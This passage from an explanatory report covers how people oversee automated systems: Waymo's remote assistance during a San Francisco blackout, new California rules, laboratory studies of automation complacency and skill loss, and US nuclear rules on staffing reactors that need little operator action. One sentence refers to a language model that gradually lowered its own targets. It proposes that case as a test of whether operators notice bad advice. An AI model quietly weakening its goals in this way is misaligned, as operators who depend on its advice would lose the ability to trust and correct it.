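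Missy Cummings, who directs a robotics centre at George Mason University and used to advise the US road safety regulator, told Axios that the blackout was "not an edge case" because California loses power all the time. She called for federal regulation of remote operations, including a backup for catastrophic failures, in Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*. A second control centre would help if the first one lost power, but it would have shortened December's queue only if it had brought more agents. Both Cummings and Koopman want companies to meet extra permit requirements once their fleets pass a certain size, which makes sense if one event can cause every car in a city to send a request.

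Smith focuses on what a car does while it waits. The car industry uses a different scale of automation from Sheridan and Verplank's. At level 4, a car must be able to reach a safe state without human help, while at level 3 a person has to take over when the system asks. Smith argues that a car that simply pauses in a live traffic lane, where a human driver would not, arguably belongs at level 3. He wants the industry's standard to set a minimum for what counts as a safe state.

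Having cars pull over and wait would probably do more good than adding agents, because a late answer would then delay the passenger but not trap an ambulance. It would also protect the city when the mobile network fails and no number of agents can help. However, a car in a gridlocked intersection may have nowhere to pull over, so it would have to make the decision before entering. Smith and Koopman's proposals therefore work best together, with cars that wait out of the way and a company that takes them off the road early.

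### How many agents, and where they work

According to Waymo, it had about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any given time in February 2026, or one for every 43 cars. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that about half work in the Philippines and the rest in Arizona and Michigan. A specially trained US team deals with collisions, police and emergency services. Waymo has not said how many agents were working on the evening of the blackout, 20 December, and at the hearing it would not say how many it had added for surges.

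The ratio alone is a poor measure of whether there are enough agents, because the number needed depends on how often cars request help. One agent for 43 cars may be more than enough if each car needs help once a day, but far too few if each needs it every five minutes. The February ratio may also be out of date. Waymo's cars gave over 400,000 rides a week then and more than half a million by November, according to Nusca (2026) in *What California regulators want from Waymo*.

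The agents in the Philippines drew the most criticism. Bilal Mahmood, one of the city supervisors who called the hearing, asked how Waymo could justify relying on them in a San Francisco emergency. Jain replied that their location had made no difference in the blackout, and the published delays support his claim. A signal typically takes 150 milliseconds to travel between a car and a US centre and 250 milliseconds between a car and a centre abroad, a difference that hardly matters when the queue lasts minutes.

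Markey's office has a better argument about qualifications. Waymo's overseas agents must hold a local driving licence but not a US one, and no other company in the survey has such a policy. Someone who judges whether a car may pass a stopped school bus needs to know American traffic law, wherever they work. Waymo could meet that objection by testing its overseas agents on US rules, without moving anyone.

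The survey also found that companies give their remote staff different powers. Tesla's staff can take control of a car and drive it at up to 10 mph, so signal delay matters much more for them than for an agent who answers a question about a stationary car.

### What regulators now require

California adopted new rules for driverless cars on 28 April 2026. They distinguish a remote driver, who performs some or all of the driving in real time, from a remote assistant, who gives the car information or advice. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) and the announcement by the California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), describe the main duties. Companies must:

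- answer calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds, a rule that took effect on 1 July 2026;
- direct their cars to leave an emergency zone within two minutes of an official message;
- train remote assistants, who need a driving licence (a foreign one counts) and must be able to immobilise a car;
- report each time a car gets stuck in a traffic lane and someone has to retrieve or drive it.

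The 30-second rule directly addresses the 53-minute call, but it covers calls from officials, not requests from cars. Neither document mentions a minimum number of assistants or a limit on how long a car may wait for an answer. A company could meet the rule by moving assistants from the cars' queue to the telephones, which would leave more cars stopped in the road.

The reporting rule has a similar gap. The DMV counts a car as stuck only if someone has to retrieve or drive it, so a car that waits ten minutes for an answer and then drives on doesn't qualify. More than 96% of December's long stops would go unreported to the DMV for this reason. The CPUC does count stops of two minutes or more, but Waymo treats its regular reports of them as confidential. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) describes how the company initially withheld the December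 figures too, citing trade secrets. Waymo released them three weeks later.

San Francisco wants those data made public. It has also asked the state to require emergency plans that grow with a company's fleet, and to have companies test them in joint exercises. The CPUC's *Track 1A Decision* (2026), proposed that September, covers matters such as permits and airports but not emergency planning or remote staffing. SB 1246, a bill before the state legislature, would set further requirements for remote assistants, remote drivers and the technicians who attend stalled cars, according to the California Senate Committee on Transportation (2026).

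Markey's office found no federal standards for remote assistance as of March 2026. Markey asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration to investigate and said he was working on a bill. Some other countries have written the human role into national law. Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving requires a technical supervisor, a person who can remotely deactivate a driverless vehicle and approve manoeuvres it proposes. The vehicle must also bring itself to a safe stop if it loses the connection. This requirement would help if the mobile network failed, but the cars in San Francisco mostly had a working connection and were waiting for remote staff to respond. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides for licensing the companies that run vehicles with no responsible driver on board.

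California's new rules also let the DMV restrict where a company's cars may drive. Previously, it could only suspend or revoke a permit. On 11 November 2026, the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways after several had entered an active construction closure. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides everywhere. During the blackout, cars had waited for approval that most of them probably did not need. The freeway ban points to the opposite risk. If the software detects nothing unusual about a closed lane, it sends no request, and no agent gets the chance to stop the car. The ban does not show that Waymo's cars are more dangerous than people, since the company reports 82% fewer crashes with injuries than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million miles.

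## Experiments on how well people supervise automation

A Waymo car requests help when its software detects a problem, but most people who supervise automatic systems have to notice problems themselves. Gaube and colleagues describe three things that oversight may require of a person, in increasing order of difficulty: taking over when the system fails, detecting its errors, and combining human and machine judgement so well that the pair outperforms either alone. Experimenters have studied all three, mostly with students who used an unfamiliar system for a few hours.

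### Missed failures on a simulated flight

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) gave the first experimental evidence that automation complacency harms performance. Across two experiments, 40 people flew a simulated aircraft on a personal computer in four 30-minute sessions. They steered by hand and managed the fuel while an automatic routine monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. Participants were supposed to catch the malfunctions that the routine missed.

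For some participants, the automated routine's reliability stayed constant, either high or low. For others, it switched between high and low every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people with constant reliability caught far fewer failures than people with changing reliability. In the first experiment, the averages were 33% and 82%. The constant group included people with low reliability as well as high, so high reliability alone does not explain the difference. People also seem to check less when a system behaves consistently.

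When participants only had to monitor the automation, they caught nearly all the failures, however reliable the routine was. The trouble came from competing tasks, rather than from the inability to watch an uneventful display for long that Bainbridge had warned about. Looking less often at something that rarely needs attention can be a sensible way to divide one's time. It becomes dangerous when the supervisor has a lot of other work, as an operator would after taking on two more units because AI agents handle the routine problems.

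*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review, found complacency in experts as well as beginners. It links complacency to automation bias, which can lead people to fail to act because the system raised no alarm, or to follow the system's wrong advice. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) cites flight-simulator studies in which professional pilots made such mistakes about 55% of the time, even though available information would have exposed the error.

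### Slower decisions after a failure

Even when a failure is obvious, the person who takes over may respond slowly. Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The out-of-the-loop performance problem and level of control in automation*, had people make navigation decisions with the help of an expert system, a program that applies rules drawn from specialists' knowledge. When the program failed, the participants had to decide by themselves, and those who had been less aware of the situation took longer.

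Endsley and Kiris varied how much of the decision people kept, which strongly affected how much situation awareness those people lost. Situation awareness means knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. The researchers thought the most likely cause of the loss was a shift from active to passive thinking. A person who has to choose a route compares the options and remembers why some were bad, whereas someone who only watches a program choose may remember just the result.

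A better alarm would help with the missed failures in the flight simulation but not with this delay, because an operator who hears the alarm at once still has to work out the state of the plant before acting.

### The trade-off across 18 experiments

In 2014, Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments that had each compared at least two degrees of automation. They counted a system as more automated if it did more of a given function or took over later functions in the sequence from acquiring information to carrying out an action. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues compare the result to trees, which fall harder the taller they are. More automation improves performance while the automation works but worsens it when the automation fails.

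The experiments had measured very different things, so the analysis used only rankings. Within each experiment, it ranked the conditions by degree of automation and by performance, and compared the two orders with a statistic called Kendall's tau. Without ties, it is

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

where $n$ is the number of conditions, $C$ is the number of pairs that come in the same order on both rankings, and $D$ is the number that come in opposite orders. Three conditions make three pairs. If performance improves with every step in automation, $\tau$ is 1. If it gets worse in two of the pairs and better in one, $\tau$ is −1/3. The averages were:

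| Measure | Experiments | Average $\tau$ with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it failed | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |

These figures measure how consistently the measures moved together, not the size of the change. The evidence on failures is also fairly limited. With more automation, performance after a failure got worse in five of the nine experiments, showed essentially no trend in three and improved in one. Endsley and Kiris's experiment showed one of the clearest declines (−0.84). The method can also hide an effect. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, automating the execution of a task hurt recovery after a failure, but the experiment scored close to zero because recovery did not get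 steadily worse with each level of automation.

The trade-off looked steepest where automation went from analysing information to choosing an action. In the six experiments that crossed this boundary, the average for normal performance was +0.68. The average for performance after a failure was −0.90, but only two of the six measured this, and both came from the same research group. If the finding holds, automation in advisory mode could weaken an operator's ability to cope without it. The operator still enters every valve setting by hand, but the automation has already chosen the action by recommending the setting.

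### Licensed crews in a nuclear simulator

In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning objected that these results may not apply to complex work. Only four of the 18 experiments used anyone other than students, and one of those gave military personnel a task outside their field. Just one of the four, a study of air traffic controllers, measured performance after the automation failed, and it found no effect of the degree of automation.

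In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning then looked for the trade-off in a more realistic setting, using data from licensed operating crews in a full-scale nuclear plant simulator. The crews carried out test procedures on the plant's pressure relief system, either manually or with one of three degrees of computer support. Their situation awareness rose as automation increased. The expected effects on workload and on performance after a failure did not appear.

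Wickens and colleagues replied that a relief valve had failed to close, but the computer support had never failed. A working program that helps crews with faults would be expected to help them with a stuck valve. The awareness questions had asked which measurements mattered most, not what their values were, so a crew could score well without knowing whether a valve was open. With only eight crews per condition, a difference between one crew and three crews mishandling a fault could easily be due to chance. The crews reported feeling more out of the loop as automation increased.

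The nuclear experiment gives good reason to doubt that automating procedures always dulls trained operators. It does not show how they would respond if the program skipped a step or recommended the wrong one. Wickens and colleagues agree that the question is still open for real workplaces.

### AI advice during plant faults

A European research project has tested AI support on a simulator of a formaldehyde plant. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *Managing the unexpected*, recruited 92 people, mostly master's students in chemical engineering, and analysed data from 87. Each of the four groups had one more kind of support than the last. The first worked with ordinary alarms and paper procedures. The second also had its alarms sorted by priority, the third had procedures on the screen, and the fourth had an AI adviser that detected faults early, explained the likely consequences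 and gave steps suited to the situation.

Every participant faced three faults. In the first, the automatic pressure control of a methanol tank failed, and in the second, the tank's main nitrogen supply failed. In the third, a cooling fault threatened to overheat the reactor and set off a flood of alarms. The operator had to keep the reactor from overheating for 18 minutes, the time a colleague in the field was assumed to need to repair the cooling.

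| Support added | Effect in the two tank faults | Effect in the alarm flood |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms sorted by priority | Fewer alarms in one fault, otherwise little change | Participants held out longer and fewer let the reactor overheat |
| Procedures on screen | Faster response to one fault | No clear improvement |
| AI adviser | Faster reaction and recovery, and fewer alarms | No clear improvement |

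With the AI adviser, participants reacted to the easier faults and recovered from them faster than with on-screen procedures alone. In the alarm flood, the only significant difference was that people with the adviser acknowledged more alarms. Sorting the alarms, a much simpler technology, helped more in the flood. That result calls for some caution, because each comparison between groups involved about 30 statistical tests, of which one or two would come out significant by chance. The longer survival time ($p = 0.002$) is more convincing than the finding that fewer people let the reactor overheat ($p = 0.034$).

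An earlier paper from the same project, *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024), looked more closely at how the adviser affected people. It compared 47 people, probably including many of the same participants, with and without the adviser, which combined a probabilistic model of the plant, built on expert knowledge, with a reinforcement-learning program that suggested exact settings. People who had the adviser reacted and recovered faster, followed the operating guidelines more accurately and reported less workload. The plant's final condition was about the same in both groups. The paper contradicts itself on which group performed better overall, so its timings and plant outcomes are more useful than its overall scores.

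People with the AI adviser also had lower situation awareness. Eye tracking showed that during a critical alarm they looked mainly at the AI's suggestion and the controls, and less at the procedure. Among them, those who followed the suggestions most closely had better awareness than those who strayed from them, but also reported a higher workload. Following the advice may have helped them understand the plant, or those who already understood it may have seen that the advice was right.

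Abbas and colleagues treated the adviser's suggestions as correct, and all three scenarios involved faults in the plant. Like the nuclear experiment, these experiments therefore measured how much good advice helps, not whether people would catch bad advice. The lower awareness is a reason to test that next. A realistic test could copy Rosenthal's language model, which gradually lowered its own targets, and record how far a trained operator lets them fall.

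### More failures than any plant would have

The automation in laboratory experiments fails far more often than industrial equipment because a session with a participant may last only an hour, which is too short to study faults that occur once a year. In the 1993 flight simulation, even the more reliable routine missed two malfunctions every ten minutes, or 12 an hour, a rate that would be unacceptable in an industrial controller.

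In the driving study *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026), the automation silently failed to detect a motorcycle in every automated trial, and the participant had to avoid a collision. The researchers had also told participants that the system was still in development and might make detection errors that led to collisions. Participants therefore had more reason to expect a failure than a commuter whose car has driven itself safely for two years.

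People who expect failures watch for them, so participants in a laboratory probably miss a smaller share of failures than operators in a plant would. After four trouble-free years, the operators at Yokkaichi would have much less reason to expect a failure. The 737 MAX crews also handled a real failure worse than Boeing had expected from its simulator tests.

Laboratory experiments overstate the total number of missed failures, however. At a 33% detection rate, a person would miss eight of those 12 failures an hour. If a controller failed once a year, an operator who caught only 10% of failures would miss fewer than one a year on average. Because failures are easier to catch and far more common in the laboratory, someone who applied laboratory scores directly to a plant could underestimate the danger of a single failure and still overestimate the yearly harm from automation.

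The effect of using students is harder to judge. They have little training and nothing at stake, which probably makes them worse supervisors than professionals. But they also spend too little time with the automation to lose any skill, so they may recover from a failure better than an operator who has not controlled the process by hand for years.

A fairer test would give each participant a long period of reliable automation and then a single unexpected failure. This would require many participants because each person yields only one result. Estimating a 20% miss rate to within five percentage points would take about 250 participants.

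### Measured and predicted skill loss

People supervising automation can become complacent within 20 minutes, whereas their skills fade over months or years. Airline pilots provide some of the best evidence on skill loss because they use automation for most of each flight and can be tested in simulators.

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) asked 16 airline pilots to fly routine and unusual scenarios in a Boeing 747-400 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots' ability to scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand was mostly intact, even when they said they rarely practised these skills. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding on the next navigation step and recognising a failed instrument. Pilots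 whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse on these tasks.

A larger study found that hand-flying suffers too. In *Flying the Needles*, Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) had 126 airline pilots fly a precision approach by hand, using only basic instruments. Long-haul pilots, who make far fewer landings, flew it less accurately than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted accuracy better than total flying experience did. The two studies are compatible, because a pilot can fly safely but less precisely than a colleague who practises more.

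Neither study followed the same pilots over time. Both compared different pilots at one moment, so the conclusion that skills decline without practice is an inference from those differences. A medical study came closer to measuring a decline directly. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) examined four Polish centres that had begun using AI to highlight possible growths during bowel examinations. In examinations without AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced it and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so changes in the patients or the doctors' workload may explain part of the fall.

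For operators of process plants and data centres, the evidence so far consists mostly of predictions. Uptime Institute's *Preventing skill decay as AI use expands* (2026) describes skill decay as an often overlooked operational risk. It reports that 40% of data centre operators see fewer human errors as a potential benefit of AI, down 11 percentage points from 2025. That figure measures what operators expect, and their skills may not have changed. The World Economic Forum article applies Bainbridge's argument to office work, using the example of a lawyer who spends two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts, but it does not measure any lawyer's skill.

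Industrial companies could measure operators' manual skill fairly cheaply. Every year, each operator at Yokkaichi could do the same half-hour of manual control on the simulator Yokogawa used to train the controller there, with the level's average deviation from its target as the score. After a few years, the plant's managers would know whether operators were getting worse at manual control.

### What helps

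**Periodic manual operation** is well supported as a short-term aid to monitoring. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems*, used a similar flight simulation. Participants watched the automation for 40 minutes, catching few of its failures, and then did the task by hand for ten minutes. When the automation resumed, they caught significantly more failures, while people who had never taken over did not improve as much. This supports Bainbridge's advice to give operators some manual control in every shift, although nobody knows how long the benefit would last in a control room. The result for long-haul pilots suggests that regular practice also preserves manual skill. The drawbacks of manual practice depend on the process. Running a distillation column by hand might use a little extra steam, but a diabetic patient who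 doses by hand for practice accepts worse glucose control that night.

How well simulator training works seems to depend on what people practise. According to *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, simple practice does not overcome complacency, and neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias. Experiencing failures may help more. In *Misuse of automated decision aids*, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) exposed some participants to wrong diagnoses from an automatic aid during training and only warned the others about them. Those who had seen the errors later checked the aid more carefully, though still not completely. None of the 18 experiments in the 2014 meta-analysis used this kind of training, so its figures may be too pessimistic for operators who have had it.

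**Better displays** may help people supervise automation, but the evidence for them is weaker. If people respond slowly because they do not know what the controller has been doing, a screen that shows its state and next move ought to help, and some individual experiments have found that clear displays do. The meta-analysis found no such effect across its experiments, but it included so few that it could easily have missed one. In the formaldehyde plant experiment, people who said they understood the AI's suggestions better had higher situation awareness, but the experiment did not vary the explanations, so it cannot show that better ones would raise it.

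No plant would make its controller worse on purpose, even though the 1993 result might suggest varying a system's reliability from time to time. Endsley and Kiris's results seemed to favour a middle level of automation, where the person keeps part of the decision. The meta-analysis found no level that had benefits without drawbacks. It recommended leaving people some part in choosing and carrying out actions wherever their performance after a failure matters a great deal.

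Another approach is to adjust the level of automation to the operator's performance. In one version of the 1996 experiment, only people who were monitoring poorly had to take the task back. Abbas and colleagues propose almost the opposite, that the AI system offer to take over when a program predicts the operator will fail, with the operator having to approve. They trained the program on records of the plant, its alarms and the participants' actions, and it predicted with 95.8% accuracy who would fail in the alarm flood. A takeover might rescue the plant that day, but the operators who most need practice would get less of it. The offer would also come during an alarm flood, the one situation in which the AI adviser had shown no clear benefit.

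## US nuclear rules for reactors that need little operator action

If people supervise automatic systems unreliably, designers can try to build processes that stay safe when nobody intervenes. Several companies are developing small nuclear reactors on this principle. In 2026, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian reactors, adopted a framework called Part 53. It sets lighter requirements for operators at plants that do not depend on them for safety.

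### A core that reacts less as it heats up

In a reactor, neutrons split uranium atoms, which releases heat and more neutrons that can split other atoms. Reactivity measures whether this chain reaction is growing. Power rises when reactivity is above zero, falls when it is below zero and holds steady at zero. In many designs, reactivity falls as the core heats up, because hotter fuel captures more neutrons without splitting and because materials expand, which lets more neutrons escape.

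Take a reactor that is running steadily when a control rod, which absorbs neutrons, slips partly out of the core. This adds 30 units of reactivity, and each degree of warming removes 3. If $T$ is the rise in the core's temperature, the reactivity is

$$\rho = 30 - 3T$$

The power rises and the core warms. After 4 degrees of warming, 18 units of reactivity are left, so the power is still rising. After 10 degrees, the reactivity is back to zero. The temperature may overshoot a little, but it settles 10 degrees above its old value without any sensor, computer or person. If the core normally runs 200 degrees hotter than its coolant, and the heat flow is proportional to that difference, the power settles 5% higher than before.

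The feedback works like the proportional controller on the water tank and leaves the same kind of lasting error. The core stays 10 degrees too hot until an operator or an automatic system pushes the rod back in. But the gain comes from the fuel and the shape of the core, so nobody can switch the feedback off by mistake.

The feedback also works in reverse. If cold coolant chills the core by 10 degrees, the reactivity rises by 30 units. A reactor that shut down because it overheated can start up again as it cools, so it still needs control rods or something similar. *Proposed 10 CFR Part 57* (Dickson, Balazik and Kennedy, 2026), a briefing by NRC staff, lists both requirements for very small reactors (microreactors). The core's reactivity has to fall when its power rises, and the design has to include devices that shut the reactor down quickly and keep it shut down.

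### Heat that continues after shutdown

A reactor keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops, because the fragments of split atoms continue to decay. This decay heat is about 6% of full power just after shutdown, 1% after an hour and 0.5% after a day. For a reactor that normally produces 20 megawatts of heat, that is about 1.2 megawatts, 200 kilowatts and 100 kilowatts respectively.

Most large plants remove decay heat with pumps, which need electricity. Passive cooling relies on processes that need no pump, such as warm coolant rising while cool coolant sinks, or heat radiating from the reactor vessel to the air around it. If a passive system can remove 150 kilowatts, the 20-megawatt reactor keeps getting hotter for more than an hour after shutdown and then begins to cool. The fuel has to survive the peak temperature. This is easier in small cores because they have more surface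 area per unit of heat.

The two mechanisms can't handle every accident. Canceling a disturbance of 3,000 units would take a temperature rise of 1,000 degrees, and the fuel might fail first. An earthquake could break the passive cooling system, or debris could block it. A leak can release radioactive material even from a reactor that has shut down and cooled. These risks are reasons to keep independent safety layers.

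People can also build a fault into a reactor before it runs. Passive safety makes such factory errors more important, though it can remove opportunities for error in the control room. NRC's *Licensing Requirements for Microreactors and Other Reactors With Comparable Risk Profiles* (2026), a proposed rule, gives the example of a fusible link, a part that melts at a certain temperature to trigger a safety device. If a factory worker installs the link wrongly, nobody may be able to inspect or test it once the reactor is assembled.

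### What changed after Three Mile Island

The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania strongly shaped the older rules for operators. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the command to close, not that it had closed. The operators believed the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted.

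The NRC responded with stricter rules for control rooms, training and staffing. Plants had to give operators a direct indication of whether relief and safety valves were open or closed, which Part 53 also requires. In 1982 Congress directed the agency to issue rules and guidance on operator training. NRC's *Interim Staff Guidance Augmenting NUREG-1791* (2026) describes the change in staffing. Before the accident, a plant needed only an operator at the controls and a senior operator on site or on call. A 1983 rule set minimum numbers of licensed operators for every shift. Plants also added a shift technical advisor to help the crew recognise and diagnose unusual conditions.

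The minimum numbers of operators suit large water-cooled reactors. NRC staff write that these minimums could require too many or too few operators for a new design. A company that wanted a different number had to ask for an exemption.

### Five conditions for a plant that does not rely on operators

Part 53 took effect on 29 April 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors*. Companies can still apply under the older rules, Parts 50 and 52, instead.

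The new framework has separate operator rules for "interaction-dependent-mitigation" plants, which need people to act in some accidents, and "self-reliant-mitigation" plants, which do not. eCFR's *Facility licensees for self-reliant-mitigation facilities* (2026), part of the government's online code of regulations, sets five conditions for the self-reliant class:

1. The plant meets the safety criteria without counting on anyone to limit the effects of an accident.
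2. The risk analysis shows acceptable results for the events it covers, again without human action.
3. No function required for safety depends on a human action that the analysis counts on.
4. The plant's response relies only on features that credible human errors cannot disable and that will not need manual operation if equipment fails.
5. The backup layers of protection do not depend on any important human action either.

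The NRC decides whether a design meets these conditions when it approves the plant's operating licence.

The fourth condition covers harmful actions people might take as well as their failures to act. If a maintenance worker could leave a valve shut and block the passive cooling, the design would not meet the condition unless engineers prevented that mistake, for example by removing the valve. Equipment that does not work by physics alone is also acceptable if it has engineered protection against human failures, so an automatic system with pumps could qualify in principle.

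This approach differs greatly from Boeing's analysis of MCAS, which counted on pilots to stop the function without measuring how often they would succeed. A reactor designer who avoids assuming that operators will step in successfully can now get lighter operator requirements. European AI law instead imposes a general duty to provide human oversight of high-risk systems.

### Operators under a general licence

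A self-reliant plant still has operators, but the NRC does not examine and license each one, as it does at plants that rely on operators. Instead, under eCFR's *Generally licensed reactor operators* (2026), a general licence covers anyone whose job at the plant may involve working the controls and who follows the licence's conditions. The licence is valid only at plants where the holder works, and it lapses when the holder no longer has such a job. The NRC can suspend it for an individual who breaks the rules or endangers the plant.

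eCFR's *Facility licensee requirements* (2026) lets operators at reactors that need little operator action approve a departure from the plant's licence conditions in an emergency, if the public needs immediate protection and no permitted action would clearly provide it. At a plant that relies on operators, a senior operator makes that decision.

The same section allows load following, in which a plant automatically changes its output in response to outside signals, such as demand on the electricity grid. The existing rules for large plants do not permit this. Part 53 requires a way to immediately refuse any demand that could threaten safe operation, but an automatic control system or a protection system with extra-cautious limits can do this. No operator has to approve the changes, so load following is at about level 7 or higher on Sheridan and Verplank's scale.

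### What an applicant must supply

The required evidence appears mostly in eCFR's *Defining, fulfilling, and maintaining the role of personnel in ensuring safe operations* (2026). Whichever class a plant belongs to, the applicant has to provide:

- an analysis that assigns each safety function to people, automation, active or passive equipment, or the reactor's inherent properties;
- a description of what operators and automation do in normal operation, emergencies, maintenance and tests;
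- workplaces that follow current human-factors principles wherever people support safety or emergency response;
- displays of the plant's safety status, trends, approaching limits and any safety system that someone has bypassed;
- a staffing plan, and programmes for training, examining and keeping operators proficient, all of which need the NRC's approval;
- a programme for learning from operating experience.

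Operators in both classes must also be able to start a shutdown immediately from wherever they are working.

If a plant relies on its operators, the applicant must use human-factors analyses to show that the proposed crew is large and qualified enough. Under the NRC's staffing guidance, reviewers check how the tasks fit together, whether one job contains conflicting duties and how the crew copes in demanding situations. For instance, a senior operator responsible for overseeing the whole plant may lose track of its overall state while adjusting equipment. In 2021, NRC staff supported the reactor company NuScale's plan to operate without a dedicated shift technical advisor. They relied partly on a test of the proposed control-room crew and an analysis of its tasks.

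The staffing plan for a self-reliant plant must show that generally licensed operators will continuously monitor the fuelled reactors and that someone will always be responsible for them. The case for the plant's safety depends more on the reactor's design.

Every Part 53 plant needs an engineer or someone with similar qualifications whom operators can consult when their training and procedures do not cover a situation. This person can be off site. NRC staff have previously accepted a response time of up to ten minutes, and under NRC guidance, plants should have two means of communication that the same event is unlikely to disable. That guidance covers plants with individually licensed operators, but the NRC says its advice on engineers may also suit other Part 53 plants.

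A rule that the NRC finalised in October 2026 also lets applicants use analyses and test data from reactors demonstrated by the Departments of Energy and War as evidence. *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026) reports that applicants still have to meet the NRC's requirements and identify any differences in design, site or hazards that could affect safety. For example, if a passively cooled reactor was demonstrated in a desert, an applicant building one in Alaska might have to show that snow could not block the air vents.

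### Microreactors that run from a distance

On 1 May 2026, the NRC proposed another framework, Part 57, for microreactors and other reactors with similarly low risks. An executive order set a deadline of 23 November for the final rule, and in May the NRC's staff expected to publish it on 1 December.

To qualify, a design would have to ensure that nobody outside the controlled site received more than 1 rem of radiation in a severe postulated accident, about as much as an American gets from natural sources in three years. It would also need the physical feedback and passive cooling described above. Each reactor could hold at most 10 tonnes of uranium, plutonium and thorium, but its power would not be limited.

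Part 57 would permit remote monitoring and remote or autonomous operation. Applicants would have to describe the design features and working arrangements that make these safe. Power Magazine reports that one licensed operator could oversee a fleet of reactors. The NRC specifically invited comments on remote and autonomous operation, so these provisions may have changed since the proposal.

The proposed rules for operators are lighter than those in Part 53:

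| | Part 53, plant relies on operators | Part 53, self-reliant plant | Proposed Part 57, operator-independent plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test for the class | Does not meet all five conditions | Meets all five conditions | Needs no operator action to stay within 1 rem |
| Operator's licence | Individual | General | General |
| Initial training programme | NRC approves it | NRC approves it | NRC inspects it but does not approve it first |
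| Staffing plan | NRC approves it | NRC approves it | NRC approves it |

Under the Part 57 test, a plant would count as operator-independent if nobody had to act in an accident, even if a wrong action could make the accident worse. Part 53's fourth condition also takes such errors into account. The Part 57 proposal deals with them elsewhere. For example, it would require a control area to follow human-factors principles if a credible mistake there could push the dose over the limit.

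Remote operation of reactors raises the same problem that Waymo had in San Francisco, where one event caused many cars to need help at once. If an earthquake shook ten reactors and one operator needed five minutes to check each, the last reactor would wait 45 minutes. Although a waiting car can block an ambulance, a reactor that shuts down and cools itself can wait safely as long as the earthquake has not damaged its cooling.

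### Where AI would fit

Part 53's operator sections have no separate rules for AI, so an applicant assigning safety functions would treat a learned controller as automation. In its 2023 AI strategic plan, the NRC distinguished four levels of use, from software that informs a person's decision to software that decides without human intervention. The plan is not a licensing rule, and it does not settle how an applicant could prove that a learned controller is reliable enough for a safety function.

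Inherent safety could make it easier to use AI for ordinary control. A learning program might adjust the power to meet demand, while physical feedback and a separate protection system dealt with accidents. The applicant would still have to analyse the program's worst actions, such as pulling out the control rods as fast as their motors allow. Such a withdrawal would be the source of the 30 units in the earlier example, or of many more.

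### Should staffing follow the design?

The main argument for the new rules is that a plant's staffing should match the needs of its design. The Breakthrough Institute's *Part 57* says that rules written for large reactors may add cost and delay to small, simple ones without a matching gain in safety. It cites decades of experience with university and research reactors.

These rules matter to developers because of the cost of staffing. Suppose a plant needs five rotating crews of four licensed operators, and each operator costs $200,000 a year. If the plant runs 90% of the time, the 20 operators add about 40 cents to the cost of each megawatt-hour at a 1,200-megawatt plant and about $25 at a 20-megawatt plant. If the operators contribute nothing to safety, the money would be better spent on inspecting the reactor or its factory.

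It is hard to establish whether operators contribute nothing when nobody has run the reactor. *Top US Nuclear Regulator Is Rewriting Its Rules*, a news item from the Society of Environmental Journalists, notes that no commercial microreactor is operating anywhere in the world. By the statistical standard used for Yokkaichi, if a demonstration reactor runs for two years without needing an operator, that rules out only rates above 1.5 events a year that need one. Physical claims are easier to test, because engineers can measure in a few experiments how much reactivity a core loses with each degree and how much heat its passive cooling removes. This gives a reactor that relies on these physical effects an advantage over a plant whose safety depends on people or learned software, as long as the tests cover the conditions the reactor will encounter.

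Remote links are another weak point, because if one fails, the operator can no longer monitor the reactor or shut it down. An automatic shutdown would solve the safety problem, but it could leave a remote community, one of the markets the NRC expects for microreactors, without heat and electricity in winter. A false command could be worse than a lost link, so equipment at the reactor has to reject unsafe instructions whoever sends them, much as the local control system does at Google's data centres. The NRC's proposal would require a cybersecurity programme based on the possible consequences of an attack. Even the Breakthrough Institute warns that the assumptions behind remote and autonomous operation could create "a new set of boundary problems".

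The hardest objection is that a plant can meet all five conditions for every event in its safety analysis and still have an accident that nobody analysed. The NRC acknowledges in its Part 57 proposal that it "cannot predict every possible scenario", and gives this as the reason for letting generally licensed operators override licence conditions in an emergency.

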